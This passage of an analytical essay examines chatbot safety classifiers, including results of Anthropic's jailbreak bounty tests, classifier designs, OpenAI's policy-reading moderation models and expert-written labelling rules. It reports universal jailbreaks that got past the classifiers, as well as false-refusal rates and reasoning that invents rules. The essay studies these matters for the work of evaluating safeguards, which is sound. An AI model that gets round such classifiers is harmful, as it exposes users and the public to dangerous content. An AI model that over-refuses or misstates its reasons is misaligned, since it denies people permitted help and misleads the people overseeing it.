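The system had looked secure after months of testing, but it failed within a week in a harder test, a public demonstration in February 2025. The 339 people who passed at least one of the demonstration's eight levels spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their attacks to be universal. The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways, because they got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

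The first system also made more mistakes on specialist questions. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam collection but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. The developers attribute this to the classifier's limited ability, since larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. The rules could also be part of the cause, because their list of harmless chemistry covers cooking, cleaning products, batteries and school experiments, but little that a research chemist would ask about. A chemist could probably have added the missing categories in an afternoon.

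### A cheaper successor

In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four versions that the developers built one after another. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious failures | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
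|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The second version reads requests and answers together because testers had found ways to exploit classifiers that judged them separately. The last version starts with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activity. The chatbot already computes that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. The system sends the most suspicious traffic, about 5.5% of the total, to the larger classifier and then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. This works well because the probe and the classifier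 tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total computational overhead of about 1% for one of its larger models.

People attacked the last version for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack that got the chatbot to answer all eight questions. That is the best result in the table, but one failure is very little to base a rate on. If the last version had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The versions are also harder to compare because they guarded different chatbots, and the developers changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two versions.

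Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares it with the rise of 0.38 points reported in 2025. In the table, where the developers measured all four versions themselves, the rate drops by about a third from the first version to the last, and the two versions in between refused less than the last. The last version's rate comes from a month in which it scored real conversations without blocking any. It counts every flagged request, including any that deserved to be flagged, though those are presumably few in ordinary traffic.

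The most informative result about human testers, given in a footnote, is that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools. No attack on that version within the programme got answers to all the questions in the full detail an unguarded model would give. The outside experts specialised in attacking such systems, so the result doesn't show how well chemists would do. Like Redwood Research's injury project, it suggests that the number of hours spent on a test is a poor measure of the test unless we also know who the testers were.

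The improvements between versions came mainly from changes to the classifiers' inputs and to how the developers combined the classifiers. The probe's training labels came from another classifier, so they required no new human judgements. Even so, the developers conclude that regular human red teaming remains essential, because a team that relies only on machine-made tests can fit its system to those tests. They also excluded from one evaluation every attacker whose conversations had been used in training, which implies that the training data includes some human attacks.

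Anthropic lists targeted examples near the boundary between allowed and disallowed content as a possible next step. This is close to what Liu and Liu proposed for robots in 2021, although Anthropic doesn't say whether experts would label the examples.

### Classifiers that read the rules

In Anthropic's system, changing the rules requires new training data and a retrained classifier. Other developers avoid this by giving the classifier the rules along with each text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely available models of this kind, based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. A games forum could give these models its policy on cheating and later change the policy without retraining them.

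Experts still take part in the training. OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner for matching human experts' judgements on labelling tasks, so that it learned to apply policies in general, including ones that had not yet been written.

How well it carries over is less clear. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on a test that uses several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right under all of them.

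| Model | Right under every policy | Score on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 |
| Larger model after it | 46.3% | 82.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 |

The scores in the first column look worse than they are because errors accumulate across policies. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would be right on all ten only 48% of the time. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one that reads the policy. So labels are still useful for complex risks, at least where a developer can afford that many.

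Reading a policy for every text also takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. Like Anthropic, it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which texts need the slower one that reads the policy. *LPG* (2026), a paper on making such classifiers faster, found that those that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower than those that don't. *Jev-Guard* (2026) saves time by first picking the relevant branch from a tree of policies and then classifying the text. The two steps take 240 milliseconds on average, and the classification step alone is 93.7% accurate. The first step picks the right branch 93.1% of the time, so in about one case in fourteen the system makes an error before applying any rule.

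There is little independent evidence on these classifiers. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for them, notes that an earlier test relied on instructions like "Never use emojis", which is very different from deciding whether a conversation breaks a safety rule.

The rules, which anyone can read, explain what the classifier is supposed to do, as an expert's reasons for a label do, but the classifier may do something different. *ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that a label alone doesn't show whether the model applied the policy correctly, and has its classifier give a reason based on the policy before each decision. This helps only if the stated reason is what led to the decision. OpenAI warns that its models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy they were given.

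### One rule, many labels

Experts can save time by writing rules instead of reviewing individual examples. If a chemist spends an hour on one rule and a language model generates 10,000 examples from it, each example takes about a third of a second of the chemist's time, compared with four minutes when two specialists review each example. The saving grows with every further example, and a classifier that reads the rule directly can apply it to any number of texts.

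Mistakes also multiply, as they do with augmentation rules. A wrong rule mislabels all 10,000 examples, and having three people label each one wouldn't help if all three followed the rule.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of the technology company Cisco measured how much the wording of a category's definition affects labels. They had the language model GPT-5.4 classify 392 conversations using six definitions of the same category, four of them published by other organisations. For hate speech, the definitions led to different labels on at most 2% of conversations, but for non-violent crime the figure was between 21% and 59%. A short definition doesn't settle whether, say, copyright infringement counts as non-violent crime, so each reader has to guess.

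Their remedy is a much longer document. The rules for harassment run to more than 300 lines, with exceptions and worked examples. People decide what the category should mean, and a language model drafts the text and checks it for contradictions. Several models from different companies then label real conversations. Where they disagree, the program looks for the gap in the rules and proposes a change for a person to approve. Over a series of these changes, the F1 score of the harassment rules rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

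With the long rules, disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. Models also followed the rules more consistently than people did. For non-violent crime, three annotators with the full document failed to agree on 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three language models. For harassment, the gap was small (4.3% against 3.8%). Some of the annotators' disagreement arose because they often filed a conversation under one category when the rules allowed several. Better training might have fixed some of this, though Berlin and Swanda argue that repeating it every time the rules change would be too expensive.

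Labels can be consistent and still inaccurate, since a clear rule can be wrong. Under the long rules, the best models still disagreed on 191 labels, and most of those checked were truly ambiguous. Often the rules didn't specify how suspicious to be of the user. Someone has to decide that, because collecting more labels won't settle it.

One sensible way to use scarce experts is to consult them when models disagree. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) observes that cases near a policy's boundary are rare and the most likely to need expensive expert judgement. It has several models vote on generated images and treats a split vote as a sign that an expert or a clearer rule might help. The method would miss cases where all the models give the same wrong answer, as they might for a disguised request. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rechecked a widely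 used set of chatbot requests. Of the requests marked safe, they relabelled 18.7% of the adversarial ones as harmful, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary ones. Some of the new labels may be wrong, but the difference suggests that disguises fool automated labellers more than they fool people.

Google appears to combine several of these approaches in its advertising business. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that classifies advertisements using relevant examples, which lets the company act on a new kind of violation within days. When Google replaced crowd labels with a few hundred expert ones, the expert labels gave better results only if the experts agreed with each other at a level above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to the technology site KOCPC. Agreement among the dermatologists who checked image labels for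 *CleanPatrick* was far below that level.

### The missing comparison with and without experts

None of these developers reports an experiment that isolates how much the experts add. For labels, OpenAI comes closest, with a model that improved from 32.5% to 46.3% after training of the kind that used expert judgements. But the model also got a lot of practice at the task, and labels from crowdworkers or another language model might have helped just as much. Anthropic's test without harmless rules shows that the rules matter, but non-experts could have written many of the rules it removed, such as those about making a sandwich and explaining game theory.

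A direct test would have chemists write one constitution and capable non-chemists write another, perhaps with a language model's help. Every later step would be the same, with the same attackers, who wouldn't know which system they faced. This would add little expense compared with a bounty programme. If the two systems did equally well, the experts' time would be better spent on testing.

The developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic leaves out some details of its method for security reasons, and Cisco keeps its rules private because they describe harmful behaviour. Both reasons are legitimate, but outsiders can't check the rules for mistakes. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested versions of Anthropic's successor system, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

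A refusal rate of 0.05% measures how often the classifier steps in, not how much harmful material it lets through in real use. That false negative rate matters most for safety, but it is also missing and very hard to measure. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier missed a tenth of those, reviewers would have to read about a million conversations to find one miss, which would take more than 33,000 hours at two minutes each. Developers therefore rely on paid attackers, whose success rate depends on their skill, tools and rewards, all of which may differ for someone who really wants a weapon.
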